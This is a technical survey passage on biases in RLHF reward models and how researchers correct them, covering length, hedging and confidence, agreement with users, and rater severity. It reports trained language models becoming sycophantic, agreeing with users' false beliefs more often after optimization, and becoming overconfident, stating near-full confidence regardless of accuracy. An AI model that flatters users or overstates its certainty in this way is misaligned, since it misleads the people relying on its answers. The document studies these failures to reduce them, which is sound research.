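*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces correlation with mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent, so it can detect nonlinear relationships. Suppose the longer response is equally likely to be A or B. The mutual information between a reward model's choice and which response is longer is zero if the model prefers the longer response half the time, about 0.16 bits if it does so 73% of the time, and one bit if it always does.

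Their training objective is

information about the votes − λ × information about which response is longer

where λ sets how much weight the correction gets. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss takes care of the first part. For the second, a small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses and guesses which one is longer. The classifier learns to guess well, while the reward model learns representations that make guessing harder. Since the reward model's choice depends only on these representations, it can't contain more information about length than they do.

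The method assumes that the better response is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. It also records only which response is longer, because Li and colleagues found exact lengths too hard to predict from the representations. This gives up some of the advantage of mutual information. A reward model that favored the longer of two short answers and the shorter of two long ones might avoid the penalty, since overall it could choose the longer answer half the time.

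In the main length experiment, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest of the methods compared, but most of the correlation remained. Some of it may reflect genuine quality. The preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so rater bias isn't an obvious explanation. The reward model may have learned to score longer responses higher because of how it generalized, as other reward models did with jargon.

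Li and colleagues then used the corrected reward for reinforcement learning on a Llama 3.1 8B model. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and an AI judge preferred them 54.3% of the time. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2. Most of that gain came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. Scores on the other eight rose by about 0.9 points on average, though the score on one reading test fell by 4.5.

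### Length terms in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into its formula for the votes. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a length term:

log-odds that a rater picks y over z = DPO's reward gap + α × (length of y − length of z)

The developer chooses α in advance. As in BA-DPO, the language model learns less from votes that the added term already explains. In the exact solution, adding the term is equivalent to subtracting α from the reward for each token.

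Even a small α has a large effect. With α = 0.005, a response that is 100 tokens longer loses 0.5 in reward. At β = 0.1, this divides its odds by exp(5), or about 148. With α = 0.02, the value published for R-DPO, its odds fall by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Unlike R-DPO, BA-DPO estimates the size of its bias term from the votes. Ferrara and colleagues compared the two methods on MultiPref, a dataset that records who cast each vote. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Removing ties left 30,847 votes from 227 raters.

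BA-DPO requires a yes-or-no attribute, so a response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. If the longer response in every pair counted as long, 99.5% of the comparisons would differ in length, leaving almost none from which to learn about quality alone. With the 1.5 threshold, 59% of the judgments involved a long response. The long response won 73% of those, a log-odds of 0.99.

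The table shows the average length of each trained model's answers. The held-out gap is a measure of length bias in the model's implicit reward:

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, tokens | Qwen 0.5B, held-out gap (points) | Llama 8B, tokens | Llama 8B, held-out gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
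| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers and 68 to the larger model's. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase, as did a version with a separate deviation for each rater. R-DPO removed 77% of the increase in the small model and 89% in the larger one.

R-DPO removes more of the increase in answer length, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because longer answers are sometimes better. The quality scores don't show which method is better either, because on the larger model the AI judge ranked the methods in order of answer length. BA-DPO may have scored slightly below DPO there only because its answers were shorter.

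### The held-out gap

To look for bias in the reward itself, Ferrara and colleagues set aside a tenth of the prompts and used the votes on them for testing. They checked how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the response that the rater had picked. The held-out gap is

accuracy on pairs where one response is long − accuracy on pairs of similar length

A model that has learned the raters' preference for longer responses can use it to predict votes only when the lengths differ, so it will be more accurate on those pairs. In one set of runs with the small model, DPO predicted 64.0% of votes on pairs that differed in length and 52.1% on pairs that didn't. BA-DPO scored 52.6% and 51.6% on the same two groups, so it lost nearly all the extra accuracy that came from length.

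R-DPO's 46.9% accuracy on pairs that differed in length shows the problem more clearly than its negative gap does. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the model tends to favor the shorter response when raters favor the longer one. A slightly negative gap can occur even with a perfectly unbiased reward, because the raters' bias makes their votes harder to predict from quality. Suppose the better response in every pair leads by 0.4 log-odds and raters add 1 for the longer response. If the longer response is better half the time, a reward based on quality alone would predict 60% of votes on pairs of similar length and 58% on pairs that differ in length.

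The fixed penalty may explain this. At α = 0.005, R-DPO subtracts 0.99, the raters' whole measured tendency toward long responses, when two responses differ by about 200 tokens, and it subtracts more for larger differences. With the published α of 0.02, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and its accuracy on pairs that differed in length fell to 28.7%, close to the score of about 27% from always picking the shorter response.

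Li and colleagues also tried R-DPO on different data, where its effect was much milder. It shortened a Llama 3.1 8B model's answers from 701 tokens to 691. Their own method, added to DPO in the same way, shortened them to 685 and had a higher win rate against the study's baseline (49.1%, compared with 46.6% for R-DPO). A value of α that suits one dataset can therefore be far too strong for another.

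The gap can also reveal a bias that barely appears in the model's answers. Ferrara and colleagues repeated the MultiPref experiment with Markdown formatting as the declared attribute. Raters favored formatted responses about as strongly as long ones, with a log-odds of 0.98. DPO raised the small model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, within the variation between training runs. But the held-out gap was still 6.6 points, so the reward reflected the preference. BA-DPO reduced the gap to 0.4 points. On the larger model, it only halved the gap, from 6.7 points to 3.3.

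A gap near zero is the right goal only if the raters' extra preference for long or formatted responses is entirely bias. If long answers are better on average, an accurate reward should favor them and have a positive gap. If shorter answers are better but raters prefer longer ones, an accurate reward would predict fewer than half of the raters' votes on pairs that differ in length, as R-DPO's reward did.

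## Correcting for confident tone and agreement with the user

Raters may favor answers that sound confident or agree with the user, just as they may favor long ones. These two biases are easier to correct than length bias because answers to factual questions can be checked, whereas no fact determines how long an answer should be. For example, if a model states 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be right. And if a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, an answer that agrees is wrong even if raters like it.

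### Confident wording hides errors

An early experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used the truth in this way. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions about tone. One asked for a cautious answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Online workers, who were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

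The table shows how many answers had a factual error according to each group, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Online raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The researchers found eleven times as many errors as the raters did in assertive answers, but less than twice as many in cautious ones. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers per instruction, so their error rates are rough.

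Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious answers shorter, so those answers contained fewer claims that could be wrong. A side effect like this would make length bias hard to measure, but it is less of a problem here because the researchers could compare the error rate raters found in each style with the true rate.

A separate group of raters scored overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive wording raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

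### Raters avoided hedging rather than seeking emphasis

Raters who prefer confident answers may like emphasis ("I'm certain it's...") or dislike hedging ("I'm not sure, but maybe..."). *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) looked for both in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Emphatic phrases were slightly less common in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones (2.72% against 2.95%), so raters weren't drawn to emphasis. Hedges were also less common in the chosen texts (4.47% against 5.02%), and in direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

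The quality ratings from the earlier experiment fit this pattern. The assertive instruction raised them only slightly, while the cautious answers scored worst. Neither result proves that the aversion to hedging is a bias, because people often hedge when they don't know the answer, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score different openings to an answer about a country's capital. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores are read as Bradley-Terry rewards, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. Much of the penalty may therefore come from error in the reward model rather than from the raters' preference.

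These scores also show why it matters which tendency one corrects. Suppose a developer treats assertiveness as a single scale, with hedged openings at −1, plain ones at 0 and emphatic ones at +1. The best-fitting line through the three scores has a slope of 1.34. Subtracting this linear effect leaves hedged and emphatic openings both at −0.52 and plain ones at 4.03. Hedged openings still trail plain ones by 4.55, down from 5.89. Subtracting only a bonus for emphasis would leave that gap at 5.89.

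Removing only emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" would leave most of the harm in place, because people read plain statements as confident too. A model that never hedges will still mislead its users when it is wrong. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, players relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, and on hedged ones only about 10%.

The opposite mistake is to add 5.89 to the reward for every hedged answer. The reward model would then give the same score to "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", although the first is more useful to someone asking for the capital of Mauritania. Hedging should lower the reward when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong, so the correction has to depend on whether the answer is correct.

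### Two corrections for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied a simpler form of confidence, a score from 0 to 10 that the model gives after its answer. They added random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to a response with a high confidence score than to the same response with a low one, even for responses that people had rejected.

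Their two corrections work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that is common in RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Take existing comparisons in which one response is clearly better than the other, and add a prompt that asks for a confidence score.
2. Make two copies of each response, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
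3. Train the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the better response and the low-confidence copy of the worse one.
4. Use the retrained reward model in PPO as usual.

The loss in the third step is

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ turns a gap in rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability. Each term compares two copies of the same response, so differences in content cancel and only the confidence score can change the result.

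The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from the response, gets a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares r̂ with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − running average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled to 0–1. If the running average is 1.0, a response that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 when the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 when it states 0.2. A response that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.8 at 0.2. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response scores above average.

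The table shows results for a Llama 3 8B model that answered questions without written reasoning. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column in each group gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Right above wrong | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Right above wrong |
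|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 46.1 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 | 46.5% | 42.5 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 54.8 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 39.9 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 34.9 | 0.49 |

The third row shows what an uncorrected reward model does when the training prompts ask for confidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy and calibration error add up to 99.7%, which suggests the model stated full confidence almost every time. Both corrections reduced this error with little or no loss of accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the corrected models scored 8.05 and 7.87, close to ordinary PPO's 8.00.

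However, the corrections lowered the model's confidence overall but did not much improve how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 77% confidence on every CommonsenseQA question would have almost no calibration error, but users could not use its confidence to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

The formulas partly explain this. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the reward is highest when the model states either 0 or 10, whatever its real chance of being right. PPO-M trains the reward model only to separate high scores from low ones, so its loss does not distinguish a justified 7 from a justified 10.

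Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks whether an answer is right. Leng and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids the need for new labels, but knowing which answers are right makes confidence easier to correct. If raters chose a fluent wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence in it. PPO-C has a further problem, because raters' votes don't determine the overall level of the rewards on a prompt. If that level is high, PPO-C rewards confidence in every answer to the prompt, right or wrong.

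Both corrections also concern a number at the end of the response, while users mostly judge confidence from the wording. Correcting the wording requires a way to measure how confident it sounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had people score 800 texts for assertiveness and used the scores to train models that rate new text. These models had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. How assertive an explanation sounded to people was only weakly related to the language model's internal certainty.

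### Scoring confidence against the truth

Later work reintroduced ground truth. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But this penalty also encourages overconfidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 at 70% confidence, but only 0.30 at 100%. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 at 70% confidence and still 0.30 at 100%.

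A reward can favor overconfidence even when honesty earns the most. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes a family of such rewards. For one member of the family, the expected reward is proportional to

(10p + 1) × log(10c + 1) − 10c

where p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence. This is highest when c = p. But at p = 0.5, stating 0.7 costs 0.27, while stating 0.3 costs 0.43. A model that can't judge its chances exactly therefore does better to err on the high side.

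How the model states confidence before reinforcement learning also matters. If it states nearly the same confidence every time, reinforcement learning has few other confidence levels to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with an earlier round of fine-tuning called CalibSFT. CalibSFT sets confidence targets from the model's own sampled answers and trains the model to state a wider and better calibrated range of confidence, without imitating the reasoning in its wrong answers. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

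All of this requires answers that someone can check, which open-ended tasks usually lack. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using agreement between repeated answers, or between several models, as a substitute. This check would miss any mistake that one model makes consistently or that the models share.

### Removing hedging from the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that newer reward models still penalized hedging. They tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had studied. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

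Their correction edits the reward model's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. They average this representation over hedged answers and over direct answers with the same content, and take the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then remove each response's component along that direction before the last layer scores it:

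new representation = old representation − α × (component along the hedging direction)

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. Hedged correct answers then lost less often. A reward model still preferred direct answers to hedged ones on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but it preferred hedged answers on questions where it ranked the plain answers wrongly. The correction removed much of the general penalty on hedging but kept some information about when hedging is appropriate. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

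The method gave less consistent results on statements of low, medium or high confidence. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence level it scored highest and whether it could identify the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, removing the direction fully cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of it left the correlation unchanged. In the second model, the direction apparently carried useful information as well as bias. Choosing α therefore requires questions with known answers, even though applying the correction doesn't.

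### When optimization amplifies agreement

One form of sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues summarize how strongly raters favor it with one number per prompt. They pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, convert the agreeing answer's share of the votes to log-odds, and average the results, weighting answers by how often the starting model writes them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When the average is positive, gentle optimization makes agreement more common.

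Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still have a negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat any correction 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.60. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so very gentle optimization would make agreement slightly rarer.

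Strong optimization can reverse this because its outcome depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. At β = 0.1, the same rewards multiply the odds of agreement by about 52. The absurd answers almost disappear, and the other agreeing answers become more common than the corrections.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

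They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where it earned a higher reward and less common on the others. A model also agreed with mistaken users more often after PPO training than before.

The 30–40% figure describes reward models, so it doesn't show how often raters favor agreement. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Tone may also have affected the 30–40% figure. The instructions for agreeing answers prohibited the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, which would tend to produce unhedged answers. A reward model that penalizes hedging could therefore appear to reward agreement, a possibility that Shapira and colleagues acknowledge.

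Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Comparing raters who wrote the prompt with independent raters could test the second explanation. Prompt writers will often hold the belief expressed in their prompt, so their bias should be stronger. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

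Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. To choose λ, let p be the starting model's rate of agreement on a prompt, M₁ the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its correcting answers.

1. Optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), so the odds of agreement go from p/(1 − p) to p/(1 − p) × M₁/M₀.
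2. The penalty divides the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(λ/β), so the odds become p/(1 − p) × exp(−λ/β) × M₁/M₀.
3. The odds return to their starting value when exp(λ/β) = M₁/M₀, which gives λ = β × log(M₁/M₀).
4. If M₁ is no larger than M₀, optimization doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

For example, suppose β = 0.1, every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correcting answer scores 0.8, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Then M₁/M₀ = exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4. Optimization raises the odds of agreement from 0.43 to 3.17, so the model agrees 76% of the time. The penalty of 0.1 × log(7.4) = 0.2 cancels the difference in reward and restores the rate to 30%. A penalty of 0.1 would lower it only to 54%.

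When scores vary within a group, the difference between the averages is not enough to set the penalty. If half the agreeing answers scored 1.3 and half scored 0.7, their average would still be 1.0, but the penalty would have to be 0.43.

Among all models that agree with the user no more often than the starting model, the penalized one is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary optimization would produce. A flat penalty lowers the rate of agreement only as far as needed to meet that limit. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers, or of any two correcting ones.

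Restoring the starting rate, which is the anchor BA-DPO uses, still leaves a model that agrees with 30% of false claims. Zero is a better anchor here, because a model should never agree with a plain factual error. No finite penalty brings the rate to zero, but a penalty of 0.41 would lower it to 5% in the example.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level, although agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Their experiments test the amplification but not the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. However, nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training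 than a cruder one.

### Implicit agreement and unsettled questions

Using the penalty correctly requires knowing when the user is wrong. Suppose a model agrees with correct users 90% of the time, and the reward favors neither agreeing nor disagreeing with them. Applying the 0.2 penalty when users are correct as well would reduce that rate to 55%.

Fein and colleagues found a similar problem when they took questions that each reward model could answer and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement, as the researchers had done for hedging, couldn't reduce these errors without drawbacks such as less agreement with users who were right.

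Correcting for agreement with the user also requires a way to detect it, and agreement is often implicit. Someone who asks why experts lie about climate change implies that they do. A model can go along with this belief by listing reasons experts might lie, without explicitly endorsing it.

Optimization makes the agreeing answers that a detector misses more common. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses a fifth of the agreeing answers at random. With the 0.2 penalty, the agreement rate is then 49% instead of 30%, and the detector misses about two-thirds of the agreeing answers. A larger penalty affects only the answers the detector catches, so even an unlimited one would leave the rate at 39%.

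Some questions, such as whether a city should cap rents, have no settled answer and so no false belief to penalize, but a developer could still ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite views. Suppose an answer in favor of the cap scores 0.6 higher than one against it when the user supports the cap, and 0.2 lower when the user opposes it. If the user's view adds the same amount to whichever answer matches it, then the answer in favor of the cap has a 0.2 advantage regardless of the user's view, and agreeing with the user adds 0.4 to either answer.

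This separates the two without deciding who is right about rents, but it doesn't show that the 0.4 is bias. It probably is if the user wants a neutral assessment, but a user preparing to argue for the cap at a public meeting may need an answer that takes their side.

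## Correcting for differences between raters

The corrections for length, confidence and agreement mostly treat the raters as one group. But raters also differ from one another, and developers may want to remove some of those differences too. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, list three that are typical when people grade work: severity, consistency and a tendency to use only part of the scale. Personal taste is a fourth:

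- Severe raters give lower scores than others to everything, and lenient raters give higher ones.
- Some raters stay near the middle of the scale, while others jump to the ends.
- Some raters pick the better answer more reliably than others, which is what κ, the choice consistency, measures.
- Some raters favor a feature such as length more than others do, which is the difference that BA-DPO models.

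Suppose a lenient rater scores two answers 4 and 3, and a severe rater scores the same answers 2 and 1. Both think the first answer is better by one point, and the average scores of 3 and 2 preserve that difference. But if the severe rater had seen only the first answer and the lenient rater only the second, the scores would have been 2 and 3, ranking the worse answer higher. Asking one rater to compare the two answers avoids this problem, because the rater's severity applies equally to both.

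How a rater uses the scale hardly matters in comparisons either, since a rater who gives 5 and 1 where others give 4 and 3 still picks the same winner. But an unreliable rater still pulls the vote toward 50%, and a preference for length still helps the longer answer whenever the lengths differ.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that in a comparison, a rater who prefers A to B can't say that both are bad. Developers who want that information have to collect scores, but then they face the problem that some raters score more harshly than others.

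### The many-facet Rasch model

The obvious correction is to subtract each rater's average score, but a rater with a low average may simply have received bad answers. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre and colleagues applied to laboratory certificates, avoids this by estimating the raters' severity and the quality of the answers together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

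log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Quality belongs to the answer and is what the developer wants to know. Difficulty belongs to the criterion, because it may be harder to score well on factual accuracy than on coherence. Severity belongs to the rater. The threshold measures how hard it is to move up from one score to the next.

For example, on a four-point scale with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 and a criterion of difficulty 0, an answer of quality 1 scores an average of 3.7 from a rater of severity −1, 3.2 from one of severity 0, and 2.5 from one of severity 1. Raising severity from −1 to 0 lowers the average score by about 0.4 points, while raising it from 0 to 1 lowers it by about 0.7, because scores bunch up near the top of the scale. Adding a fixed number of points to a severe rater's scores can't reproduce this uneven effect.

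Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also give each rater their own thresholds, so that the model can describe how the rater uses the scale. A rater whose thresholds are far apart mostly gives middle scores unless an answer is very good or very bad. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, a rater of severity 0 gives an answer of quality 0 one of the two middle scores 73% of the time. With thresholds of −3, 0 and 3, this rises to 95%.

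The model can only estimate how severe raters are relative to each other. If we add 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every answer's quality, the changes cancel and the model predicts the same scores. Analysts therefore choose a zero point by convention, for example by setting the average severity to zero. A pool of uniformly harsh raters then looks like an ordinary pool that received worse answers. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it matters when a score has a fixed meaning, for example when a platform removes comments past a certain score.

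Raters must also grade some of the same answers, directly or through a chain of other raters. Suppose two raters grade one batch, two others grade a second batch, and the second batch scores a point lower. The second pair may be harsher, or the answers they graded may be worse, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that fits these models, warns that the output is then ambiguous, although comparisons within each connected group still hold.

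The overlap can be fairly small. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes a design with 180 ratings, 83% fewer than a complete one, that still links all the judges, examinees and essay topics. Having fewer ratings makes the estimates less precise.

### Summaries scored by 15 people

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early summarization research. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Agreement between pairs of raters was only 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

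Most raters' severities were close to zero, but three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe ones, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

The correction changed which language models ranked highest. By average score, a model called T5 came first, followed by one trained on news summaries and one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had received lower raw scores because their raters were harsh, and they note that Rater 10 and other severe raters had scored the model that ranked first after the correction.

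However, severity probably doesn't explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. A related statistical model with no rater terms had already moved the leading feedback-trained model from third place to second.

The study also fitted the Rasch model to each source of summaries separately, because a joint version had identification problems. Each fit needs its own zero point, so the comparison between models depends partly on where those zero points lie. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

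*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether correcting for severity changed which AI judges agreed best with human graders when scoring essays. The analysis, which was registered in advance, estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half. Some judges swapped places, but the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. Severity did matter when the scores themselves were used, rather than just the ranking of the judges.

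### AI raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the Rasch model to compare AI raters with people. Their data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about each social media comment they read. The questions ranged from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Here, a severe rater is one who is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful.

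Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models on 70 of the comments. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Because this method measures the models against the human scale, it shows how far they differ from people but not whether the models or the people are right.

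A single severity value for each model was too simple, because the models were less severe than expected on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech but generally more severe on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Subtracting a model's average severity would therefore leave errors in opposite directions on different questions.

Severity also varied with the order of the questions and the group a comment targeted. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly more severe. The largest effect divided the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. The models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

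The Rasch model also revealed a problem that agreement scores didn't show. On the question about violence, the AI models agreed well with one another (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the estimated thresholds between the five answer options were out of order. Each step up the scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should require a more violent comment than the step before it. Because the thresholds didn't follow this order, the Rasch analysis suggests merging some of the options.

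The choice of scale made less difference for ranking comments. The scale Sachdeva and Boudol built from the AI ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92).

### An offset and a slope for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for severity and use of the scale after training a reward model. The method fits a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

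A generous rater has a high offset. A rater who spreads answers widely across the scale has a steep slope. The difficulty is that many raters provide only a few ratings, and a line through six noisy points can be badly wrong. PEBS therefore moves each rater's estimates toward the average of all raters, a technique that statisticians call shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance of the estimate)

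On PRISM, where ratings run from 0 to 100, the offsets have a variance of 115.7 between raters. Individual ratings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 23.5, or a variance of 552, so an offset estimated from six ratings has a variance of about 552/6 = 92 and a weight of 115.7/(115.7 + 92) = 0.56. If those six ratings average 20 points above the usual level, PEBS sets the rater's offset to 11 points above average. The offset would be 16 points above average with 20 ratings and 19 points above with 144, the most that any rater gave.

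On PRISM, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's held-out ratings by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for all raters, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the reduction from PEBS fell to 5.88%. On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the offsets, which alone gave a gain of 7.46% on PRISM. Correcting only the slopes gave 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so it comes from learning which raters score generously rather than what each rater likes.

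PEBS doesn't improve the prediction of which of two answers a rater prefers. The offset cancels when two scores from the same rater are compared, and a positive slope keeps them in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without the correction. The correction is useful for combining scores from different raters or for measuring the size of a difference as well as its direction.

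Shrinkage improved the estimates for about 72% of raters but worsened them for 28%. A rater whose true offset is 30 points below average, but who gave only six ratings, would typically get an estimated offset of about −17. If members of a minority group tend to give fewer ratings, PEBS moves their estimates the most toward the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to the decision. Replacing individual offsets with group averages wouldn't work well, because gender was the only demographic trait clearly linked to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

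### Trusting a judgment less

PEBS and the Rasch model estimate a rater effect and remove it from the score. Another approach leaves the judgment unchanged but gives it less influence, either by reducing its weight in training or by lowering κ, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

Discounting votes can't replace subtraction when the bias affects every vote. In the opening example, length bias gave the longer answer 62% of the votes, although the shorter one was better. Subtracting the bias corrects this, but halving the weight of every vote leaves the vote share at 62% and the fitted gap at 0.5. Setting κ to 0.5 for every vote doubles the fitted gap to 1.0, because under the model, raters this unreliable would reach 62% only if the longer answer were much better. Discounting helps only if it discounts the biased votes more than the others.

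Developers therefore need a way to tell which votes to discount. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving more weight to votes from raters who do better on its consistency checks, but a rater with a stable bias can pass those checks.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates reliability from disagreements. Its algorithm alternates between inferring the true preference on each pair and updating its estimate of how reliable each rater is. If most raters share a bias, such an algorithm can mistake the biased choice for the true preference and lower its reliability estimates for the raters who chose differently.

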